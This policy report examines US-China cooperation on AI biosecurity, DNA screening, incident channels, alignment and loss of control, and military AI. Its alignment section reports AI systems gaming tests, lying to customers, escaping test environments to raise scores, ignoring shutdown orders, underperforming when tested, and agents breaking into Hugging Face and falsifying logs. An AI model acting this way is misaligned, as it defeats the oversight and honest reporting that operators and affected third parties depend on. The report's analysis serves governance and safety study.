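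In a project with many stages, real help at each stage can make only a small difference to how many people finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five stages and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five is about 3 per cent. If a chatbot raises the chance at each stage to 60 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to about 8 per cent. Among 77 people, about six would then finish instead of two, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

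An expert who passes each stage 90 per cent of the time would finish 59 per cent of the time. A tool that raised the chance at each stage to 95 per cent would lift the chance of finishing to 77 per cent. The expert gains only half as many percentage points as the novice at each stage, but the expert's chance of finishing rises by 18 points, compared with about 5 for the novice.

Experts can also recognise bad advice, which novices in the trial often followed, though experts need less help. Researchers find experts harder to study because there are few of them and their skills vary widely. A trial of novices therefore cannot show how much AI would help a small, trained team, and it is only partly reassuring that fewer people belong to such teams.

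### AI-designed viruses

The clearest evidence that AI can help experts comes from viruses that infect bacteria. In *Science* in August 2026, Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, reported using AI to design complete virus genomes. Their software, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from the genomes of living things in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. The researchers tested about 300 designs. Sixteen became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, which describes this as the first time generative AI helped compose a complete, functional genome.

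These viruses cannot infect people, and doctors may one day use similar ones against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The researchers started from a tiny, well-studied virus and already knew how to build and test the software's designs. The experiment therefore shows that experts can use design tools to produce working genomes, but not that the tools can make a human disease more dangerous, which is a harder task.

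Automation may gradually reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tried more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients over six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

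### How developers judge their own models

AI companies have mostly responded to the uncertainty with precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models had become better than biologists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. None of these judgements measures how much more likely an attack has become.

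Small trials run by AI companies add little certainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, describes a test in which people without scientific training planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the report says that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. A trial that small can miss a real effect, so the question should be treated as open.

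### Is using the weapon still the hard part?

In the CEPA article that called an international AI agreement premature, James Lewis doubts that better weapon designs matter much. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. They are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He argues that AI can help people design more sophisticated weapons but doesn't change the practical difficulty of an attack or the reasons to avoid one. As evidence, he says that nobody has used a biological weapon "other than in a salad bar and a subway car".

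Lewis's history is inaccurate. The salad bars were in Oregon, where members of a religious sect gave about 750 people salmonella in 1984. The subway car presumably refers to Tokyo, where the sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in 1995, but sarin is a chemical weapon. Lewis leaves out the Japanese army, which spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Estimates of the dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Lewis also leaves out the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. According to Hindustan Times, they infected 22 people, killed five and led 32,000 to take preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

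Even with these cases included, the record partly supports Lewis. Japanese troops fell ill during their own side's attacks in 1942. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, yet its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. The deadly attacks came from an army with a research programme and, according to the FBI, from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A panel of independent scientists later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's case. Expertise seems to have separated the deadly attacks from the failures, and chatbots might supply it. Lewis's argument depends on AI helping only with design, and not with any later step.

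In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra agrees with Lewis that getting information from a model is only one small step. An attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and faces technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Chan, in the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, thinks AI may also help attackers spread an agent, which would otherwise be a major bottleneck, but cites no trial that shows this.

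The risk of infecting their own population and army deters governments much more than it deters small groups whose members are willing to die or want an epidemic for its own sake. Lewis's objection is therefore stronger against fears of a new arms race between states than against fears of terrorism.

### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has nearly 190 parties, but its weakness became clear within a decade. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind from a military plant.

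From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Governments have not resumed negotiations on a protocol since.

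Inspection is also harder for biology than for missiles. Lewis recalls that early arms control proposals considered restrictions on breweries, because weapons makers could use much of the same equipment. An inspector who found fermentation tanks would still have to work out how their owners meant to use them.

A 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The group covers scientific cooperation, new technology, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's institutions and budget. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the group's ninth session in August 2026. Delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often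 it would report. The mechanism matters for AI because the treaty has only a few permanent staff and no standing body of scientists to judge whether a new tool changes the danger.

The delegates remained divided over transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, equipment and expertise for peaceful purposes, which the treaty encourages. Others insist on their right to refuse a transfer that could contribute to a weapon. The working group, like the CCW, decides by consensus, so this dispute could also block the proposals on science.

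The group has only five days of negotiation left, probably in December 2026, since it has met every December since 2023. The Tenth Review Conference will consider the group's recommendations in 2027. A modest result, such as the science mechanism and further talks on verification, seems more likely than a return to the 2001 protocol.

### Trump's offer of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Whether AI could detect a secret weapons programme is a technical question, but the offer was also a diplomatic move. The United States had ended the last serious attempt to add inspections to the BWC, and Trump was now saying that verification was possible and that the UN might play a constructive part.

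Trump did not say which sites the system would monitor, what data governments would hand over or who would judge the results. He introduced the idea by blaming the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", an awkward way to ask for access to Chinese laboratories because officials in Beijing would naturally take the remark as an accusation against China.

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov welcomed the idea. Moscow had little reason to object, since Russia and China have long called for new talks on a legally binding protocol and blame Washington for the deadlock. Both governments can support verification in principle while opposing a system that the United States designs and runs. Many developing countries also want a binding protocol, along with promises of scientific cooperation that Washington has resisted.

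The offer has had little visible effect on talks between Washington and Beijing, where Bessent has worried about terrorists with weapons rather than inspections of Chinese laboratories.

### Checking who orders synthetic DNA

Scientists have concentrated on measures against terrorists, which do not require governments to inspect each other's laboratories. The most developed of these measures is the screening of DNA orders. Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA made to order by companies, or print it on a benchtop machine. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous agents, and their staff check who the customer is. Even an attacker with perfect advice from a chatbot might need materials that a careful supplier would refuse to sell.

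The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, people and institutions with federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and has several requirements:

- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has verified.
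- Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with narrow exceptions for offline use.
- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend it to the whole market, and part of the industry wants this. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed alongside leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial as well as a public reason to want mandatory screening, because those that screen carefully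 now compete with rivals that save money by not doing so.

Scientists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only in the United States and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

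AI can also weaken the screening. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that screening software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned, according to Hindustan Times. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the proteins would be dangerous. Suppliers issued fixes before the study appeared, but they will have to keep testing and updating the software as design tools improve.

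The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation. The law could cover private buyers as well as publicly funded ones, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it first.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, instead requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register them so that officials can trace them, and it bars individuals from owning listed items. How far these rules cover ordinary DNA orders depends on what is on the list. BGI, a large Chinese genetics company, belongs to an international association whose members screen orders voluntarily.

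Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them without being detected.

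Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. Washington and Beijing could reassure each other by publishing which companies comply, but a public list would also help attackers, so they would do better to exchange this information privately.

### Tests and downloadable models

Chan's proposed limits on what AI models tell users about biology would be much less effective for open-weight models. RAND's researchers tested several and found their abilities close to those of leading closed models. Guerra says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Some engineers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra says it is unclear whether they will succeed and that closed models are not tamper-proof either.

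Developers of open-weight models therefore have to take precautions before release. They can test the model, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or decide not to publish it. Reflection's trial points to a weakness in how companies may decide whether to publish. The trial tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, which was already available. That comparison is a reasonable way to measure the added danger of one release. But if every developer relies on it alone, a new model only has to be no more dangerous than the worst one on the market, and safety in every country would depend on the least careful company in any of them.

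The United States and China could prevent this by agreeing on an absolute standard, a level of help beyond which neither country's developers should release a model for download. They would need comparable tests to apply it, but sharing questions about weapons with their correct answers would be risky, because an attacker could use them. Instead, researchers in each country could run trials like Active Site's, giving their own volunteers the same harmless laboratory tasks and comparing results.

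Some of this work could happen at the AI Biosecurity Lab that Britain is creating. The lab has 100 million pounds of government money and up to 200 million pounds in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Google DeepMind will also work with the lab, but no Chinese companies are among the named partners.

Foreign officials can download and test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission, but only after release, when terrorists can download them too. Cooperation before release is therefore more valuable than a foreign government's test afterwards.

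### Warnings about suspicious events

Chan proposes that the two countries exchange information about people who try to misuse AI. This would help when each company knows only part of what a person has done. An AI company in one country might ban a user who then turns to a model in the other. A DNA supplier might refuse an order without knowing that the customer had also asked a chatbot for help. Officials who compared the companies' reports could notice the pattern.

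The governments would have to agree on who counts as suspicious. Beijing might treat some users as dangerous when Washington regards them as dissidents, and each government might hesitate to reveal how it monitors its own people. A first agreement could cover only attempts to obtain weapons capable of mass killing, and officials could withhold names until the other side showed a specific reason to ask for them.

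They could also use the AI incident channel from September 2026 to report an unusual outbreak that might involve AI. Such a report would still depend on the sender's honesty, and the Soviet Union lied about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. International health rules already require countries to tell the World Health Organization about outbreaks that could spread across borders, so a bilateral channel would be most useful in the first hours, when one government suspects an attack and needs to know whether the other does too.

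### What one power can do alone

Some of these measures work without a partner, while others depend on what happens in the other country.

| Measure | If only one power acts | What a second power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Makes domestic purchases harder, but attackers can try suppliers abroad | Fewer suppliers that will sell without checks |
| Tests before release | Reveals dangers in its own models | Comparable results and an agreed limit |
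| Limits on open-weight models | Attackers download the other country's model | Most of the benefit |
| Warnings about suspicious users | Only domestic companies and police can compare reports | A view of people who use both countries' models |
| Vaccines and hospital preparation | Protects its own population | Faster help during an epidemic |

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening standards to keep selling to the United States, which would spread screening without a treaty. Hopkins recommends aligning the American rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where both Chinese and American bodies take part. Beijing could find these standards easier to accept than purely American ones. The approach would have less effect on suppliers that sell nothing to the United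 States.

The same pressure hardly exists for open-weight models, because people anywhere can download one for free and anonymously. Agreement between Washington and Beijing therefore matters most for these models, but it is also hardest to reach because China prefers open release.

Countries can defend against an epidemic without an agreement. RAND recommends obstacles at every stage, from limits on information and materials to early detection, and then a response quick enough to discourage an attack. Gronvall calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also save lives in a natural epidemic.

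## Can rival governments cooperate on alignment and human control of AI?

Companies know roughly how to make a chatbot refuse questions about anthrax, even if some requests get past the filters. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will do what its operators intend and stop when they tell it to. The United States and China therefore cannot promise each other that their AI systems will behave as intended, but they can promise to look for bad behaviour and warn each other when they find it. Experts in both countries have proposed ways to do this, most of which do not require the two governments to agree about politics.

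### How a training problem reached diplomats

Training rewards what developers can measure, so a programming model may learn to tamper with its tests. Cheating can score better than honest work. Suppose one version of a complaints agent fixes people's problems and closes 70 of 100 cases, while another falsely promises refunds and closes 90. Training strengthens the behavior that scores higher, so the company ends up with an agent that lies to customers.

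Researchers call this reward-seeking when the system pursues the score itself. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, reports a more serious case in which a model broke out of its test environment and into real systems to raise its test score. The committee also says that some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and that others deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. It drew on industry reports, not its own experiments.

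An AI agent that lies while handling complaints is a matter for one company and its customers, but an agent that breaks into outside systems can harm people in another country, whose government had no say in how the company trained it. That government might also mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised this danger before the May summit, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

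The evidence suggests that Chinese AI, like American AI, already poses a risk of escaping human control. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, put his name to a paper that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". Some people in China still saw the problem as American, because the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could feel the risks too, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

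### What Chinese officials write about losing control

TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control in the second version, alongside the Communist Party's older concern with what AI systems say. In the third, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The committee tells developers and officials to keep AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi used in Washington the same month.

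In a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that AI might develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views the party endorses, though its essays do not set policy. Chinese negotiators can now raise these risks without seeming to repeat an American idea.

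Chinese policy on agents is more practical. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the cyberspace regulator, named "operational loss of control" as a risk. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters in the story carried by The Standard that it would be the first in the world.

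The analyst Poe Zhao notes in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express) that TC260's framework is non-binding guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has the right to monitor a model throughout its development. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, has proposed such evaluators, but American law does not require them either.

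Beijing objects strongly to American calls for a slowdown in AI development. When Amodei and other American executives called for one in September, *China Daily* described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. The two remarks are consistent if Beijing accepts that the danger is real but rejects a slowdown designed by its competitors.

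### Obeying orders and holding values

Washington and Beijing want chatbots to give different answers about the killing of protesters in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but neither wants an agent that ignores an order to stop. Governments use "alignment" for both political content and human control, sometimes in the same document. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, warns that false or biased training data can damage a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal content, which in China includes political speech that the US Constitution protects. The committee lists models that ignore shutdown orders as a separate risk.

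American policy also combines the two. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for research on controlling AI systems and for the country to have leading open models "founded on American values". It also told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That September the department's testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Chinese law requires models to follow the party line, which Washington thus treats as a defect.

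Qing Yuan traces the disagreement to political philosophy, arguing that the United States and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries weigh those rights together with the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. The two sides therefore draw ethical red lines in different places on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of exporting a single set of values and would rather shape AI by the "common values of all humanity". American officials are unlikely to accept that phrase as neutral because it is one of Xi's slogans.

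Negotiators could leave values aside and compare only how well people can direct a system. Engineers in either country can test whether an agent stops on command, stays within its permissions and reports truthfully on its own work, even if their governments disagree about what a chatbot should say about Taiwan.

The separation is not perfect, because an aligned system still obeys a particular operator. If a police force orders an agent to compile a list of dissidents, an agent that obeys is aligned with its operator, but many Americans would rather it refused. A method that makes agents more obedient would help that police force too. A joint promise would be easier to defend if it covered only the ability to halt or correct a system and left each government to decide which orders the system should accept. This narrower promise would still cover the incidents that alarmed both governments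 in 2026.

### Red lines and a sliding scale

Scientists have tried to write down what no AI system should do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings that began in England in October 2023 and bring together leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

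- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

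The list covers two of the three subjects proposed for talks between governments, misuse in its third line and control in the others. It leaves out autonomous weapons.

The five lines are harder to apply than they look. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and falsified logs may not have crossed any of them. Whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as "serious". The line on deception covers only systems that "consistently" mislead their designers, and a single attempt to hide a break-in may not be enough. Companies may also use AI to build better AI so long as a person approves. These qualifiers made it easier for scientists from rival countries to sign, but they would leave diplomats a lot to settle.

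Later meetings considered how to enforce such lines. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked for research into how to check developers' claims about their systems. In July 2025 they signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which again called for red lines and for AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, also warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai about AI that escapes control by improving itself. None of these statements commits a government, but they show that prominent Chinese scientists share the concern and that at least one of them has access to the country's leaders.

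Liu Chong thinks fixed red lines are the wrong tool. Liu directs a science, technology and strategy centre at CICIR, a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Days after the September summit, Liu proposed that the two countries first agree on a common vocabulary of risk, according to 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* ("China proposes to the US a common language of AI risk"), a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post. AI changes too quickly, in Liu's view, for anyone to mark a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. Governments should instead adjust their response as a risk grows. They would need shared answers to three questions:

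- How much independence makes an AI system dangerous?
- What kind of behaviour counts as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow down or stop training?

For example, a simple scale could have three levels. If an agent exceeds its permissions inside a test, the company tells its own regulator. If the agent reaches a foreign network, the regulator warns the foreign government. If the operators cannot stop the agent, the company suspends training. Officials could move the boundaries between these levels as they learned more, without renegotiating the whole arrangement.

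A scale is open to manipulation because somebody has to decide how serious an incident is, and a government that wants to avoid embarrassment can choose a low level. A red line leaves less room for this. Working through example cases beforehand would help, because officials who have already placed a particular kind of break-in at the second level will find it awkward to argue otherwise when one happens. Chinese and American experts tried something like this in Dubai in November 2025. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 of them discussed scenarios to sort risks into tiers and to understand what each side means by "loss of control".

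Liu's proposal also serves Chinese interests. Liu wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed. Outsiders can learn less about closed models, but publishing a model's parameters, as Chinese companies do, does not reveal what went wrong during its development.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

A government that wants its rival's AI to be safe may still hesitate to help. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), by 22 researchers including Bengio, examines when that hesitation is justified and weighs four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than the government itself. It could also reveal secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for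 example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of research.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used for training | Inspectors see security systems, or a rival plants a backdoor |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A government bends the standard to suit its own companies |
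| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre | A partner uses it to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | Testing models together for dangerous abilities | The testing methods improve the rival's models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms existing claims, so it need not teach either side anything new about building AI. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a company used does not improve its next model. To guard against backdoors, the partners could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws in it. Protocols record what both sides already know, and the two sides can agree on definitions without access to each other's systems.

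Evaluations are riskier because a good test often has to bring out the most a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step". This helped measure models, but developers also built the instruction into their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to create it. Testing whether a model invents facts carries much less risk than testing whether it can attack a computer network, so rivals could begin with safer subjects. Shared computing centres are the hardest to contain because computers that run safety experiments can run almost anything else.

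Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks by judgement and did not try to compare the benefits. The areas they find safest, verification and protocols, do not directly address the central problem of making an agent obey. Verification can show that a developer ran a test, and a protocol can specify which test to run. Techniques that do change how a model behaves are more likely to make it more useful as well. Governments can therefore cooperate fairly safely on protocols and verification while keeping the most valuable safety research to themselves.

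Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet bomb without permission. An AI equivalent would be a safeguard that a developer could explain without handing over the model. A well-designed emergency stop for AI agents might qualify.

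Academics already cooperate without a treaty. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017. However, most American work on AI safety still has no foreign co-author. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, includes ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI, so scientists have a common list of problems.

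### Designing an incident warning

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents but published no rules for using it. If an AI agent being tested by an American company got into a Shanghai hospital's network, getting a useful warning to Beijing would take several steps.

**Domestic reporting.** The company must first tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Congress has not passed a general reporting law. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but usually allows them 15 days, which is too long to help a hospital whose computers have just failed. The EU also has reporting rules. Companies have reasons to delay, including lawsuits and their share price,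 so the rules would need penalties.

The two governments must then set a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo expects a warning whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent in Shanghai gained access but did no harm, it would trigger a warning under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

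The two rules could produce very different numbers of messages. If, to use invented figures, American agents entered Chinese systems without permission 40 times a year and caused serious harm twice, Triolo's rule would produce 40 messages a year and Chan's only two. Frequent messages would give the staff practice, but each would reveal something about American models. With two a year, the staff on each side might not know each other when a crisis came. The governments could combine the rules by sending a monthly list of minor cases and telephoning at once about serious ones.

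Triolo thinks the channel's contact point would need dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety bodies or new ones. They would have to judge quickly whether a report made sense, which a trade official might be unable to do, and know when to refer it to more senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

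Bucknall and colleagues advise governments to settle in advance what information a report should contain and who should receive it. For the hospital, a useful first message would include the name of the affected network, the time of the intrusion, whether the agent was still running, a statement that the company had not ordered the intrusion, and a telephone number. The hospital's engineers could act on this within minutes. An explanation of why the agent did it could follow weeks later.

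Triolo warns that the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A detailed message would reveal to Beijing what an unreleased American model can do, and the reply might show Washington which Chinese hospitals have poor defences. Neither government can stop the other from keeping what it learns, so the practical solution is to describe what the agent affected and leave out how it got in, unless the victim needs that detail to repair the damage. Liu similarly says that the two countries need not share core technology or model parameters.

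Xiao suggests that the two sides rehearse such situations, together or separately. A rehearsal would soon show whether the Chinese and American staff meant the same thing by "contained".

The AI companies would also have to be involved, because they would usually know about an incident before officials did. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the system will work. The column in The Korea Times proposes direct channels between companies and researchers in the two countries. These would be faster, but a company's engineers could not promise that their government had nothing to do with an intrusion.

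None of this works well for open-weight models. If somebody in a third country downloads a Chinese model, alters it and loses control of it, the developer won't know and so can't report it. Yet an open-weight model also helped after the July break-in, when Hugging Face used China's GLM-5.2 to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. Hugging Face chose it because the American models it tried were more tightly restricted and less useful for the job. The two governments would need a separate arrangement for flaws in widely shared models. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no common threshold or disclosure rules for these flaws, and says a single defect in an open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026 because warnings came too late.

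### The objection that safety helps a rival

Better safety techniques can make better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want. It also turned awkward text generators into assistants that millions of people would pay for. An AI agent that follows instructions reliably is more useful for both office work and military hacking. American officials could therefore reasonably question whether the United States should help Chinese companies build one.

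The usual reply is to share work that has few side effects, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. This answers the objection for definitions, incident reports and checking methods, but not for a breakthrough in alignment. If an American company found a technique that made agents much more trustworthy, the US government would have to weigh the danger of unreliable Chinese agents against the advantage of keeping reliable ones to itself. As agents became more dangerous, both the case for sharing the technique and the temptation to keep it secret would grow.

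Each government also suspects the other of using talks to slow it down. CNA reports that *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook" against China. Amodei gave that reading some support by writing, in the essay that called for the slowdown, that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". In late August Yuyuan Tantian, an account connected with China's state broadcaster, demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone.

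Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as "low" in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, but he still thinks the long-term risks will require cooperation.

An incident channel raises little of this suspicion, since a government can warn its rival about a runaway agent without slowing its own AI development. Liu's third question, when developers should stop training, does raise it, because an agreement would limit whichever country reached that point first, at present probably the United States. Negotiators who want quick results should agree on terminology for incidents and leave that question for later.

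Some former American officials argue that the talks serve American interests by showing Washington how far Beijing has advanced, what it fears and where it is vulnerable, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That is a fair reply to people who say that America gains nothing, though Chinese officials learn the same things about the United States. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should heed Anthropic's warning but not use it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

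Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has the most modest aim. He told VOA that the short-term "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Much of that work is domestic. Each government could start by requiring its own companies to report incidents, since Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has kept secret, and the same applies to Beijing and Chinese companies.

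## What happens when unreliable AI enters weapons and military decisions?

By early 2026 American defence agencies were using Anthropic's language model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). In this kind of work, the alignment problem is also a weapons problem. A model that does not do what its operators intend can put the wrong building on a target list, and that mistake can kill people even if no autonomous weapon is used.

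Armies usually answer concerns about unreliable AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. This protects people on the ground only if the person deciding can tell a good recommendation from a bad one in the time available.

### One decision from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a covered lorry beside a warehouse at night. The army operating the drone is looking for mobile rocket launchers.

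The video goes first to a target classifier, software that has learned from labelled pictures to sort objects into types. It labels the lorry a launcher, with a score of 0.9. The label could be wrong if the software learned mostly from daylight pictures, or if the enemy parked a decoy there. The score can also mislead, because people tend to read 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of being right, but classifiers often give high scores to objects unlike any they have learned from.

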